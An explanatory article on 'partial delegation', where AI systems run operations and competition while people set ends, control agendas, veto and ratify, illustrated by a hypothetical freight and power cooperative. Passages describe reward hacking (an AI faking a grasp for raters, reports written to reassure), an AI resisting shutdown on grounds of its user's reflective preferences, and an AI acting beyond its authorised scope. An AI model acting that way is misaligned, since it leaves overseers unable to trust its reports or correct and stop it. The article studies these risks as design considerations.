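# Partial delegation to AI: letting machines execute and defend while people set ends, veto and ratify

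## What partial delegation is and the problem it is meant to solve

Partial delegation is a way of dividing decisions between people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A group that adopts it, such as a firm, town or state, has its AI systems handle planning, logistics, daily operations and defence against competitors. People still decide what the group is trying to achieve. They also control which questions come up for decision, can veto the AI's proposals, and must approve the most important ones before they take effect.

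People value making some choices themselves, and they would lose something if a machine made those choices for them, even if it chose well. But human decisions are slow, and a group that insists on them may lose ground to a rival that lets its machines decide everything. Partial delegation tries to reserve for people the choices where human decision-making matters most and let machines handle the rest at full speed.

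### Choices that people value making

In *The Significance of Choice* (1986), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes two everyday choices. The first is ordering from a restaurant menu. A diner wants a dish she will like, and choosing it herself usually gets her one. Her choice is a prediction of what she will enjoy, and is only as useful as it is accurate. If the cuisine is unfamiliar to her and her friends know it well, she may eat better if they order. The second is choosing an anniversary present for his wife. Scanlon wants to choose it himself, even though she would be better at picking something she likes, because only a present he chose can show that he remembers her tastes and was willing to spend time on it.

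Scanlon calls the value of choosing from the menu predictive, or instrumental, and the value of choosing the present demonstrative. He also describes a symbolic value. Where adults normally decide a matter for themselves, taking the decision away from one of them implies that this person is not competent to make it. Process value is the value a choice has because certain people make it themselves, apart from how good the result is. It includes the demonstrative and symbolic kinds, and better prediction does not replace it. An AI system that predicted a diner's tastes perfectly would make the menu redundant. But if the system predicted which present Scanlon would have bought and then ordered it on the day, he still would not have chosen the present himself.

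Not every choice has process value, and sometimes that value is negative. Scanlon would rather not be the one who decides whether a friend or a stranger gets a job. Groups also face decisions they would rather not make.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, use an election to illustrate a further consideration for groups. Even if an AI could predict the result with certainty, announcing the predicted winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. Heidari and Mohseni also argue that a community's values are not fixed in advance. People partly work out what they care about by arguing over it, and they would lose that opportunity if a forecast replaced the argument. They concede that human direction can be biased, slow, or captured by narrow interests. They would reserve full deliberation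 for sufficiently important decisions, as legislatures do, and let people delegate many routine ones.

There is some evidence that people draw this kind of line in their own lives. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks that an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) might take over, with each respondent judging nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. Respondents were more willing to hand over travel and communication tasks than health or professional ones, and those who feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less of it automated. In their written answers, they often favoured letting the AI do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. This evidence is only suggestive, because the scenarios were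 hypothetical, losing fulfilment is not quite the same as losing a choice, and no respondent stood to lose anything to a rival by keeping control.

A choice has process value when people value making it themselves, apart from its results. They lose that value when they delegate the choice, however good the AI becomes, because even a perfect forecast of what they would choose doesn't replace choosing. If people cared only about results, the disadvantage of delegating would shrink as AI improved, and a group could hand over each decision once the machine made it better. When a choice has process value, the group must either give up that value or spend time deciding, and a competitor that doesn't value making its own choices saves that time.

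### Why competition makes this a problem

How much a group loses by keeping choices with people depends on what its rivals can do that it cannot. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the usual starting point. It imagines a world in which people control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI, whose goals differ from those of the people around it, controls 1%. One might hope that at least 99% of resources would then go, in expectation, to things people like.

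A symmetry argument by Jessica Taylor, which Christiano takes up, supports that hope. If the human side is divided into 99 groups that each hold 1%, as the AI does, and each group acquires influence as effectively as the AI, then all hundred players are in the same position and should expect the same final share. The shares add up to one, so each player expects 1/100 and the human groups together expect 99/100.

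The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain long-run influence, a human group of similar size with its own aligned AI can copy it and gain about as much. The name comes from a proof in game theory, where a player in a symmetric game borrows the opponent's supposed winning strategy. The human group has to gain *flexible influence*, meaning resources and power that it can put to a use it decides on later. An AI with one fixed goal can collect whatever serves that goal, but people who have not yet settled what they want need things useful for many purposes, such as money, energy, computing capacity or political standing.

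The word "assumption" can mislead. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai observed that the claim works better as a goal to pursue than as a premise to take for granted. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for use in arguments, but agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

The assumption can fail in many ways. Human bodies are fragile, so a rival that does not depend on human survival can make threats that people cannot match. It may also be easier to build AI for goals that are simple to check than for the complicated things people want. The failure that matters most for partial delegation is that people care how they acquire resources as well as how much they acquire. A freight company, for example, might choose not to copy a rival's profitable strategy if it meant lying to a regulator or cutting off a village in winter.

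Process value is a scruple of this sort. If part of the rival's strategy is never to wait for a human decision, a group that insists on human decisions cannot copy that part, however good its AI is, and the rival may pull ahead. The *competitive penalty* is the influence or resources that a group loses to rivals because it keeps some choices with people. Its size depends on how many choices the group keeps and how much speed matters in each.

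### Letting machines compete while people think

In 2021 Christiano proposed shielding human thinking from this pressure by "decoupling deliberation from competition". Deliberation meant working out what we want, which includes learning about the world, talking to one another and resolving disagreements. Competition included making money, political manoeuvring, advertising and war. He worried that competition shapes the people who take part in it, pushing them to adopt whatever beliefs spread most easily and to rely on whichever AI is available first, instead of waiting until they trust an AI's judgement above their own.

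Christiano gives the example of two parties, Alice and Bob. They could agree to stop competing until they had settled what they wanted, but they would have to pause both fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. He thought that too much to count on. Under decoupling, Alice and Bob take their time deciding what they want while their AI systems compete for them, earning money, fighting if necessary and keeping their owners safe. When Alice and Bob have a clearer idea of what they want, they tell the systems how to use the influence the systems have gathered. If the arrangement works, the competition has little effect on the conclusions Alice and Bob reach.

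Christiano did not claim that the separation could be complete. Persuasion is part of both thinking and competing, since Alice and Bob learn from each other by talking and can manipulate each other the same way. The balance of power may also shift while they talk, leaving one of them in a weaker bargaining position. Decoupling also gives up a benefit of competition, which takes resources away from people who reason badly. And if an AI acts on what its owner intends, a rival has a reason to try to influence those intentions. In a strange enough situation, the owner may have no settled intention, and the AI would have to interrupt her thinking to ask.

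Partial delegation keeps this division of labour but changes when people decide. In Christiano's scheme, AI systems accumulate flexible influence now and people decide later what to use it for. That suits choices whose worth lies in their results, since good results can often come later, but not choices with process value. If a town's residents want to decide for themselves how their town changes over the next ten years, influence they receive in the eleventh year comes too late, because somebody or something else has already decided those changes. In partial delegation, people therefore keep making the *reserved choices*, the decisions that the design keeps with people, while the competition is still running.

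Partial delegation deliberately keeps some coupling between human deliberation and competition. Where decoupling succeeds, people can decide as slowly as they like. Under partial delegation, every choice reserved for people may delay an operation or rule out a profitable move, and rivals can take advantage.

### The parts of the design

A hypothetical cooperative carries freight and supplies electricity. Its 20,000 members elect a council of 15, and its AI runs routing, pricing, repairs and cyber-defence. The cooperative competes with a company that sells the same services and where humans make no decisions. The members want low prices and reliable power, but they also want to decide for themselves which valleys the cooperative serves, what makes a tariff fair, and whether to merge with a neighbour.

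The table gives the terms needed to describe who does what in such an arrangement, with an invented illustration of each.

| Term | Meaning | In the cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | What the group wants to achieve, including which aims come first when they conflict | Serving remote members comes before paying a higher dividend |
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which questions and options come up for decision | The council asks for three plans for an ageing depot, one of which keeps it open |
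| Veto | The power to stop a proposal or action, without the power to put another in its place | The council stops a tariff rise |
| Reversion point | What happens if people refuse a proposal | Last year's tariff stays in force |
| Ratification | Human confirmation that a proposal or completed action needs in order to take or keep effect | A ten-year fuel contract binds the cooperative only after the council approves it |
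| Execution | All the work of reaching ends that people have already set: planning, logistics, operations, routine bargaining | The AI plans routes, buys parts and sends out repair crews |
| Standing rule | An instruction that people give in advance, under which the AI acts without asking again | If a storm damages the grid, restore hospitals first |
| Authorised scope | The limits within which an AI system may act on its own | The AI may disconnect the cooperative's own computers during an attack, but may not enter anyone else's |

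A veto and a ratification requirement differ mainly when the council isn't paying attention. A proposal the council overlooks goes ahead if the council has only a veto, but waits or lapses if it needs ratification. Ratification can also come after the AI has acted. For example, the AI might shut down a substation in an emergency and have to restore it unless the council confirms the shutdown within a day.

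Organisations divided up decisions this way long before AI. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) distinguished four steps: initiation, which produces proposals; ratification, which selects the ones to carry out; implementation; and monitoring, which measures and rewards the decision-makers' performance. They argued that large corporations, and other organisations whose managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, give initiation and implementation to the managers and give ratification and monitoring to others. Otherwise the managers would be more likely to act against the interests of the people who do bear the consequences. The cooperative's AI is in the managers' position, because the members pay for a bad contract.

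The survival of large corporations is mildly encouraging for partial delegation, because it shows that a business can compete even when the people who run it can't ratify decisions. But the rivals of those corporations had human boards too. The precedent also doesn't cover control of the agenda, which the cooperative's council means to keep even if the AI does most of the drafting. In Fama and Jensen's scheme, the managers generate the proposals. If the council could only accept or refuse the AI's proposals, it would have little say over options the AI never proposed.

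People can hold these powers on paper without using them. *Nominal authority* is the right to decide, and *effective authority* is actual influence over what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls these formal and real authority, and lists overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to a subordinate. The council would face both. If its 15 members receive several hundred proposals a week, or have two minutes to rule on an attack in progress, they may approve whatever the AI recommends. They would keep their nominal authority, but the AI would in effect be deciding. Process value depends on effective authority, because signing off on a choice does not make it one's own.

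### What the design assumes about the AI

Partial delegation assumes that the AI pursues the ends people give it and stays within its authorised scope. Both conditions are necessary. An AI that put its own ends first could use its control of operations to bypass the council. An AI that faithfully sought lower prices for the members, but broke into the rival's computers to find them, would be making a decision the members had not delegated to it. The division of labour does not make this assumption true, so a group that adopts the design has to establish it by other means.

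Wei Dai, in his exchange with Christiano, questioned whether such an AI could compete. People make mistakes about what serves their own long-term goals. An AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that overrides them, and an unaligned rival can exploit the difference. Christiano answered that he had broad instructions in mind, such as telling the AI to make him money and ensure that he remains in control of the company and its profits. He did not mean narrow ones, such as telling it to start a car company because cars are said to be profitable. Wei Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower instructions, and suspected him of relying on narrow instructions when arguing that the AI was safe and on broad ones when arguing that it was competitive. Christiano responded that the narrow versions were steps in training a more capable system, not descriptions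 of the system people would eventually use.

For the cooperative, the dispute is about how much an instruction leaves open. If the council specifies every route and price, the AI adds little and the rival wins on speed. If the council asks only that the cooperative prosper and stay under its members' control, the AI has room to compete, but it must also interpret "control", and it may treat as execution some choices that the members would have wanted to reserve for themselves.

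The members can also lose out under an AI that does exactly what they ask. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), an AI delegate may act on a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing that person's capacity to revise it. The cooperative's AI could cut costs, as instructed, by closing the depots and dismissing the staff that the members would need if they later changed course. The council could still vote for a different end, but would no longer have the means to pursue it. The authorised scope therefore has to exclude actions that would leave people unable to change their ends later.

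## Deciding which choices people should keep

The cooperative's council cannot attend to every decision. If it told the AI to refer only "the important ones", the AI would be judging what counts as important. The council therefore has to sort its decisions beforehand. It lists them, splits each into stages, asks what people would lose at each stage if the AI did the work correctly, and weighs practical matters such as how often the decision comes up. People then keep the decision by making it themselves or by setting a standing rule, or they delegate it to the AI.

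### Listing the decisions and splitting them into stages

Minutes and contracts will show the council which decisions people already make, but not decisions nobody has noticed. For example, if the AI always sends repair crews where the most customers are without power, remote households wait longest. Someone reading its activity log or the members' complaints would find that the AI has been deciding who waits. The list of decisions people keep should name kinds of decision, such as closing a depot, because a list of individual decisions would never end.

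*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that people and machines share into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

Suppose a household has stopped paying for its electricity. Gathering information means collecting payment records and finding out whether anyone in the home relies on medical equipment. Analysis means estimating whether the household will pay and how a disconnection would affect it. Someone then chooses whether to disconnect and, if so, a technician or a remote switch cuts the supply. The council could delegate every step to the AI except the choice of whether to disconnect.

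People and machines can also share the choice itself. Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale, from a machine that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores people. At one middle level, the machine carries out its suggestion only if a person approves, which is ratification. At another, the machine gives the person a limited time to stop it, which is a veto.

They wanted designers to set the level mainly by its effects on the human operator, such as workload, complacency and loss of skill. Their criteria did not include whether the operator valued making the choice, so the cooperative has to add that question itself. Models of this kind also have critics within engineering. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a commentary by Kaber, agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The council can use the four stages as a checklist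 for finding the parts of a decision, but not to predict how its members will behave once the AI does three of them. The stages also aren't independent, because an AI that fails to report the medical equipment has largely made the choice to disconnect.

### Asking what people would lose

For each stage, the council asks whether people would lose anything if the AI did that part correctly. The council assumes correctness so that ordinary distrust of the AI doesn't affect the answer. One member might want people to plan the delivery routes because the software sends lorries down closed roads. That is a good reason today, but it will no longer apply once the software improves. Another member might object to an AI deciding which valleys the cooperative serves, even if it picked the same ones the members would have. Her objection is about process value, so better software would not resolve it.

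Sometimes nobody can say what a correct answer would be. The council's members may not agree on what makes a tariff fair until they have had the kind of argument that Heidari and Mohseni want to protect. The council should count such cases as a loss.

It should also put the question to people who don't currently hold the power. Councillors may enjoy deciding, and staff may fear for their jobs. A household facing disconnection may care a great deal about whether a person hears its case.

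### Weighing frequency, time, stakes and reversibility

Even when a choice has process value, it may come up too often or too suddenly for people to make it each time. The council therefore considers four practical matters.

- **Frequency.** People can debate a question that arises once a year. If it arises 400 times a day, they can only decide in advance how to treat such cases.
- **Time available.** A choice that allows months can wait for a meeting, but one that allows seconds cannot.
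- **Stakes.** High stakes justify human attention even where the choice has little process value, because an error would be expensive.
- **Reversibility.** If people can cheaply undo a bad result, they can let the AI act and correct it afterwards.

These considerations can conflict, as when a choice has process value but is also frequent or urgent. The usual answer is a standing rule. The people who write the rule decide how to handle a kind of case, but they never look at the particular one. That is often enough for a matter of policy, such as restoring hospitals first after a storm. It works less well when the value lies in attention to one person, as with Scanlon's anniversary present.

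Where people would lose nothing by delegating, the council still has to ask whether the AI will choose well enough. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give a formal reason to answer this for one kind of decision at a time. They model a person who is uncertain about an AI's beliefs and values. Before she can rationally let it make any decision whatever, she has to trust it almost completely. Even if the AI shares her values, she must meet a condition called total trust, which for every quantity X and every threshold t requires

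E(X | the AI expects X to be at least t) ≥ t

where E is her own expectation. In words, whenever she learns that the AI expects X to be at least t, she must expect the same. If its values may differ from hers, she needs near-perfect alignment as well.

Delegating a narrow kind of decision requires much less, as their example of a bet on rain shows. The bet pays one dollar if it rains. A person thinks the chance of rain is 50%. She knows that the AI will forecast either 60% or 40%, and she considers it so underconfident that 60% means certain rain and 40% means none. The AI buys the bet whenever the probability it forecasts is higher than the price in dollars. At prices between 40 and 60 cents, it buys only when rain is coming, which she could not do alone. At lower prices it always buys and at higher prices it never does, as she would have done herself. Delegating therefore never leaves her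 worse off by her own estimate, even though she would sometimes overrule the AI if she knew its forecast, such as when it forecasts 60% and declines the bet at 90 cents.

Herrmann and colleagues add that an AI with more options than a person will also face different problems. An AI that can renegotiate fuel prices every minute will get into bargains that no human buyer has faced, so the council can't judge it by last year's purchase orders alone. In their model, an option's value depends on its consequences. The model can help the council decide whether delegation would produce good results, but the council must first have settled whether it wants to make the choice itself.

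### Evidence that people value deciding

The procedure depends on people reporting accurately what they would lose. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) used money to test whether people value deciding for its own sake. In the experiment, one participant, the principal, began with the right to make a decision that affected both her earnings and a partner's. Whoever held the right picked a project and chose how much effort to put into it. More effort made success more likely but cost more. The principal stated the lowest effort by her partner at which she would hand over the right. At that level, keeping the right and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her.

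Each of those two options amounted to a lottery with known chances and payoffs. Later in the experiment, the principals stated the sure sum they considered as good as each lottery, this time with no decision right attached. A principal who cared only about the payoffs would have given both lotteries the same value, since she had already treated them as equal. On average, principals valued the lottery from delegating about 17% more highly than the one from keeping control. To decide for themselves, they were willing to give up a lottery worth up to about 117 points for one worth 100.

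This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because the participants paid for their preference. But the decision they paid to keep had no special meaning for them, the sums were modest, and they were dealing with another person. The result may reflect a general liking for control, which people also feel over trivial matters. If so, some members will report a loss for almost any decision the council asks about, so the council should ask how large the loss is. The principals also decided alone, so the 17% may not apply to a council of 15 that has to agree.

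Surveys cover more realistic tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. Workers leaned towards letting AI fully handle 46.1% of the tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work. They were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, although the correlation was weak (−0.28, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Workers in arts, design and media leaned towards automating only 17.1% of their tasks.

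Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate how much human involvement each task required, given what AI could do in early 2025. On 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. This gap is ambiguous evidence of process value, because Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration they would need to complete the task "effectively". A worker who gave a high answer may have valued her part in the task, or may have expected the AI to do it badly.

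Distrust seems to have been the more common reason in the interviews. Of the 28.0% of participants who voiced fears or other negative feelings about using AI, 45.0% doubted its accuracy, capability or reliability, and 23.0% feared losing their jobs. Another 16.3% said AI lacked human qualities, and their concerns included losing creative control or a say in decisions. Those concerns come closest to process value.

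Wheeler and colleagues measured the role of fulfilment more directly in the survey described earlier. Respondents rated how much of a task they wanted AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). After adjustment for trust, expected savings and other factors, each additional point of worry that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling was associated with a rating 0.077 points lower. Each additional point of trust in the AI was associated with a rating 0.473 points higher, a difference about six times as large, so respondents' willingness to delegate depended far more on trust than on concern about fulfilment.

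The survey is weaker evidence that people generally want to keep the final say. Only 8.8% of the usable written answers explicitly kept review, approval, override or the final decision with a person. One respondent, for example, wanted the AI to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". These were answers to an open question about how the AI should do the task, so many respondents who cared about approval may not have thought to mention it. Respondents who wanted no AI involvement never saw the question, and they may have cared most about keeping control.

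### What stated preferences cannot show

Neither survey measured what people would give up to keep a choice, because respondents could ask for human control without facing a trade-off. Preferences may also change with experience. People may stop wanting to approve appointments after the hundredth correct one, or become stricter after a bad mistake. Both surveys also asked people about their own tasks, so they provide little evidence about how the council's members want to make decisions together.

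The cooperative could learn more by adapting Bartling and colleagues' experiment. It could offer members two packages with identical services, one in which the council sets the tariffs and one in which the AI does, and find the discount at which members would switch to the AI's package. If most would switch for 2 euros a year, the council has little reason to slow down for this decision, but it has a strong reason if they would hold out for 200 euros. Members would have to believe that the services were identical, or the discount would partly measure their distrust of the AI.

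### When the value lies in doing the work

The main objection to this procedure is that it focuses on choices, while people often value the work itself. A driver may have delivered heating oil to the same farms for 20 years. He carries the shopping in, stays for tea, and notices when a widower has stopped lighting his stove. Nothing he decides on his round needs a council vote, but the people on those farms would lose something if a machine replaced him, even if it delivered the oil perfectly. Volunteers who clear snow from the power lines together may also value doing the work. If process value often lies in care, craft or taking part, then a design that reserves ends for people and gives the means to machines will delegate much of what people wanted to keep.

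The surveys support the objection. Wheeler and colleagues use the term "experiential value" for what people get from taking part in an activity, apart from its outcome, and suggest that learning, creative work and communication may have it. One worker interviewed by Shao and colleagues was happy to leave research to AI but kept the design work, which is part of the execution: "I create my design by myself. For research, I use AI."

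Partial delegation can accommodate this, because people can reserve parts of execution too. When the council reviews the four stages, it asks what people would lose at the action stage as well as at the choice stage. The AI can order the oil and plan the round while the driver makes the visits. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), gives another reason for people to keep some practical work, since those who stop taking part in an activity may lose the ability to supervise it. The argument is conceptual and does not establish how much practice is enough. Still, a crew that never repairs a substation will probably struggle to judge whether the AI has repaired one properly.

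Reserving execution for people is expensive because the cost grows with the volume of work. A vote on a merger takes the members an evening every few years. Suppose a proper visit adds half an hour of paid time to a delivery. Visiting 40 isolated members a week would add 20 hours. Doing the same for all 6,000 of the cooperative's weekly deliveries would add 3,000 hours, or 75 full-time staff, whom a rival with automated deliveries would not need. Relying on people also limits how the AI can plan, since it cannot reroute every lorry at midnight if the drivers are asleep.

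The cooperative can manage this by reserving the visits that matter most. In a choir or a pottery workshop, however, the members value most of the work, so they would have to reserve nearly all of it and leave the AI the bookkeeping. Partial delegation therefore suits groups whose members value doing only a small share of the work. Even in the cooperative, the drivers may encounter questions of value on their rounds that nobody foresaw when setting the ends.

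### Choices people may be better off handing over

Some choices have negative process value, as in Scanlon's example of deciding whether a friend or a stranger gets a job. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that machines could sometimes relieve people of such choices. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly hold a person responsible for it. Most proposals try to close these gaps, but Danaher thinks some gaps are welcome.

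Danaher's argument begins with tragic choices, in which moral considerations conflict and no option satisfies them all. People may tell themselves that the choice was not really tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it and live with the burden. All three responses have drawbacks. If a council passes a terrible choice to a committee of doctors, for example, the doctors bear the burden. Danaher holds that autonomous machines reduce the drawbacks of delegation, but that people gain this advantage only if they accept some responsibility gaps as a good thing.

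Suppose a cold spell leaves the cooperative with enough power for only two of three valleys. Whichever valley the council cuts off, its councillors will know people there. If a machine chooses, no councillor has to live with having made the decision. That relief is worth something, but it goes to the councillors, while the families who lose power may want a person to explain the decision and answer for it. A council that never has to make the choice also has less reason to spend money on preventing the next shortage.

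A standing rule offers part of the relief Danaher describes. In October, the council can decide that homes with medical equipment keep their power and that all other homes take turns losing it. In January, the AI applies the rule. The councillors still answer for the rule and can change it, but none of them has to pick which neighbour loses power. They carry more of the burden than they would if the AI had chosen freely, but the members know whom to hold to account.

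### Ten decisions, sorted

The table sorts ten of the cooperative's decisions. The circumstances are invented, and another group might reasonably sort the same decisions differently.

| Decision | What people would lose if the AI did it correctly | Practical considerations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which valleys to serve | A say in what the cooperative is for | Rare; months to decide; hard to reverse | Keep |
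| What makes a tariff fair | The argument through which members work out their view | Yearly; weeks to decide | Keep |
| Whether to merge with a neighbour | Control over whether their cooperative continues | Very rare; almost irreversible | Keep, by a vote of all members |
| Whether to sign a ten-year fuel contract | Little | Rare; an error would be very costly | Keep, through ratification, because of the risk |
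| Whether to disconnect a household for debt | A hearing by a person | About 20 a month; days to decide; dangerous in winter | Keep the choice, with trained staff |
| Who delivers to isolated members | Company and care | 40 visits a week; costs 20 staff hours | Keep the visits; the AI plans the rounds |
| Who loses power first in a shortage | A person who can answer for the order of cuts | Minutes to decide; may be life-threatening | Standing rule |
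| Daily price changes | Little, if prices follow the members' idea of fairness | Hundreds a day; easy to correct | Standing rule |
| Whether to isolate the cooperative's own computers during an attack | Little | Seconds to decide; usually reversible | Standing rule |
| Delivery routes and spare parts | Nothing | Constant; cheap to correct | Delegate |

Trained staff can hear the disconnection cases and drivers can make the visits, so neither of these reserved choices goes to the council or the membership. This leaves the council more time for the decisions only it can make.

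The council should write down why it kept each decision. It kept the fuel contract because an error would be expensive, so it should reconsider keeping it once the AI has a long record of good contracts. That record would not be a reason to hand over the choice of which valleys to serve.

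## Setting the ends an AI system works towards

The cooperative's members have kept the right to decide which valleys it serves, what makes a tariff fair and whether it merges with a neighbour. The AI can act on these decisions only once people have turned them into instructions, which may be as short as one goal or as long as a budget with hundreds of lines. The form they choose affects how much people settle in advance, how much the AI fills in, and how often it has to ask questions.

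### Goals, limits and budgets

The simplest method is to give the AI one goal and some constraints. The council might ask it to supply members with electricity at the lowest possible cost, provided that no home loses power for more than six hours a year. The council settles the goal and constraints first, and the AI then decides everything they leave open. This takes a few meetings at the start and almost no human time afterwards.

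The weakness is that the AI has no reason to do better than a constraint requires. If the limit on outages is six hours a year, the AI will not spend 200 euros to cut a remote home's outages from five hours to one, but it will spend almost any sum to bring another home down from seven hours to six. It also gives no weight to anything the council forgot to mention.

A constraint may also move an activity elsewhere without reducing it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its researchers use AI, describes what happened after the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026. In the following week, the computing capacity allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed, but allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. That is a good result if the aim is to secure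 one model, but it would achieve very little for a group that wanted less training overall. Similarly, if the council forbids tariff rises, its AI may introduce a connection fee instead.

People can rank several goals instead of setting just one. Under a strict ranking, the AI ignores lower goals until it has done everything it can for the higher ones. If safety ranks first, the AI can always spend more on inspecting cables, so the members never receive a dividend. The council can prevent this by setting budgets. It might set aside 2 million euros for inspections and 1.5 million for remote valleys, let the AI decide how to spend each sum, and revise the amounts a year later.

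Setting budgets takes people more time than setting a single goal because they make the main trade-offs themselves. Where those trade-offs have process value, the extra time is part of what the members want. But the trade-offs can be out of date when the AI applies them. After a landslide in March, for example, the budget for remote valleys may be empty while money for repainting offices is unspent, and the AI would need permission to move it.

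### Futarchy and judging by sample

The economist Robin Hanson proposed *futarchy*, a form of government in which people vote on a measure of success and betting markets choose the policies. Suppose the members of an electricity cooperative adopt a score from 0 to 100 that combines prices, outages and service to remote homes. Someone proposes replacing the power line to the upper valley. Traders, who may be AI systems, buy and sell two assets, each paying one euro for every point the cooperative scores two years later. The market cancels all trades in one asset if the cooperative keeps the old line, and all trades in the other if it replaces the line.

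If the "replace" asset trades at 64 euros and the "keep" asset at 61, traders expect a score three points higher with a new line, so the cooperative builds one. It refunds the "keep" trades and pays holders of the "replace" asset once the score is known. The members spend time only on the score, although the cooperative may have to subsidise the market to attract traders to a question about one power line.

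The results then depend on the score. Christiano listed ways people could lose influence over the future. In one, society ends up optimising generalised versions of short-term metrics because big groups work more effectively that way. A cooperative that follows a score closely runs the same risk on a smaller scale.

A veto can also distort the prices futarchy relies on. If the council tends to block new lines when money is short, the "replace" asset pays out mainly in years when the cooperative is doing well. That raises its price even if the new line makes no difference.

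In 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a different way to extend human judgement. People judge a small sample of cases carefully, and competing AI systems fill in the rest. For example, the cooperative may have 6,000 repair requests to prioritise. Several AI systems each submit priorities for all of them, without knowing which ones people will examine. A panel of members then judges 60 requests chosen at random. The cooperative uses whichever system came closest to the panel's judgements to set the priority of the other 5,940. At 20 minutes per request, the panel spends 20 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for the full list.

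Because the AI systems compete, the cooperative doesn't have to trust any one of them. But a random sample can miss rare cases. If one request in 1,000 involves a home with medical equipment, a sample of 60 has a 94% chance of containing none, in which case the panel will learn nothing about how the systems treat such homes. The cooperative should therefore add rare and dangerous cases to the sample. The panel also decides only the requests it sees. For the others, the AI predicts what the panel would have decided, which does not preserve process value.

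### Delegating one task at a time

The methods so far give the AI an end that stands until people change it. Under *supervised delegation*, by contrast, the AI has no goals beyond its current task. A person describes the task in ordinary language, the AI works out from the context what the request covers and carries it out, and the person rates the result. Developers use the ratings to train later versions, and they mark the AI down for going beyond the task even when the user welcomed what it did. If the council asked such an AI to cut the fuel bill, it would not buy a neighbouring depot that came up for sale at a low price. It might refuse an illegal instruction, but it would not decide that it understood the members' interests better than they did and do something the council had forbidden.

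When people set an AI's ends, they miss out on help they did not think to request, and the AI won't stop them from making a series of bad choices. They also have to keep supplying tasks and ratings, and a rival whose AI never waits for human input will be faster.

Ratings also become less reliable as the work becomes harder to judge. In one experiment, a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. An AI that learns from the council's ratings could similarly learn to write reassuring reports, and the AI systems competing to match a panel's judgements could exploit the panel's blind spots.

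The cooperative can combine these methods, using budgets for the yearly trade-offs that members want to argue about, sampled judgements for thousands of similar requests, and supervised delegation for one-off jobs. Futarchy is the hardest to find a use for. It needs a question important enough to attract traders and a measure that members agree on, but the members want to decide most of their important questions themselves.

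### How broad an instruction should be

Whichever method the council uses, it has to decide how much to leave to the AI. In their exchange on strategy-stealing, Christiano and Wei Dai compared giving an AI narrow instructions, which may cause it to lose to a rival, with giving it a broad one such as "gain influence and leave me in control", which it has to interpret.

Christiano's earlier writing gives an example of the narrow kind, in which an AI learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and wants to avoid inconveniencing anyone. The AI may correct errors that she would recognise as errors, but it does not replace her short-term goals with very different ones, even if those would serve her better in the long run.

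Wei Dai doubted that an AI could compete if it relied on its user to work out which resources were worth pursuing. Christiano thought the AI would look for a strategy useful for many long-term goals. If its user expected the resources other people were gathering to be more useful than those her own AI was gathering, the AI would serve her better by doing what the others did.

Wei Dai replied that if he were playing chess against a superhuman AI, he might know that it was taking better positions, but this would not help him respond. His only remedy would be to let an AI of his own choose every move, aiming directly at winning regardless of his beliefs about how to win. Christiano, who had already said he would have little time to continue, did not answer the example. The cooperative's council would face the same difficulty if its rival began buying land and storage contracts in a pattern no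 councillor understood.

Christiano's approach also relies heavily on the AI's idea of what its user wants. In his account, a phrase like "remain in control" has to mean what the user would mean by it on reflection, because she may be unable to tell at the time whether she is in control. Wei Dai worried that an AI following its user's reflective preferences might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that on reflection she would want it to keep running. It could then resist her actual attempt to switch it off. Such an AI would not be *corrigible*, a word researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had used for an AI that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down.

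Christiano replied that satisfying people's reflective preferences was different from being corrigible. He thought people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a safeguard, even where they would not prefer it on reflection. He also argued that if a well-calibrated AI with a good understanding of people decided not to be corrigible, it would be right on average. Wei Dai pointed out that such an AI would have to learn how people want to reflect and start from the right person's views. Christiano agreed that the AI would still have to be trying to do the right thing, and said the main way the approach would fail seemed to be that the AI was not trying to do so.

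The cooperative can reduce the problem by keeping "gain influence" broad and replacing "leave us in control" with a list of specific commitments. For example, the AI stops when the council tells it to, keeps within its budgets, and signs no contract longer than five years without ratification. The goal of gaining influence can stay broad because the cooperative would lose to a rival if it gave narrow instructions there. Following the commitments literally should barely slow the AI down, since most daily decisions don't involve them.

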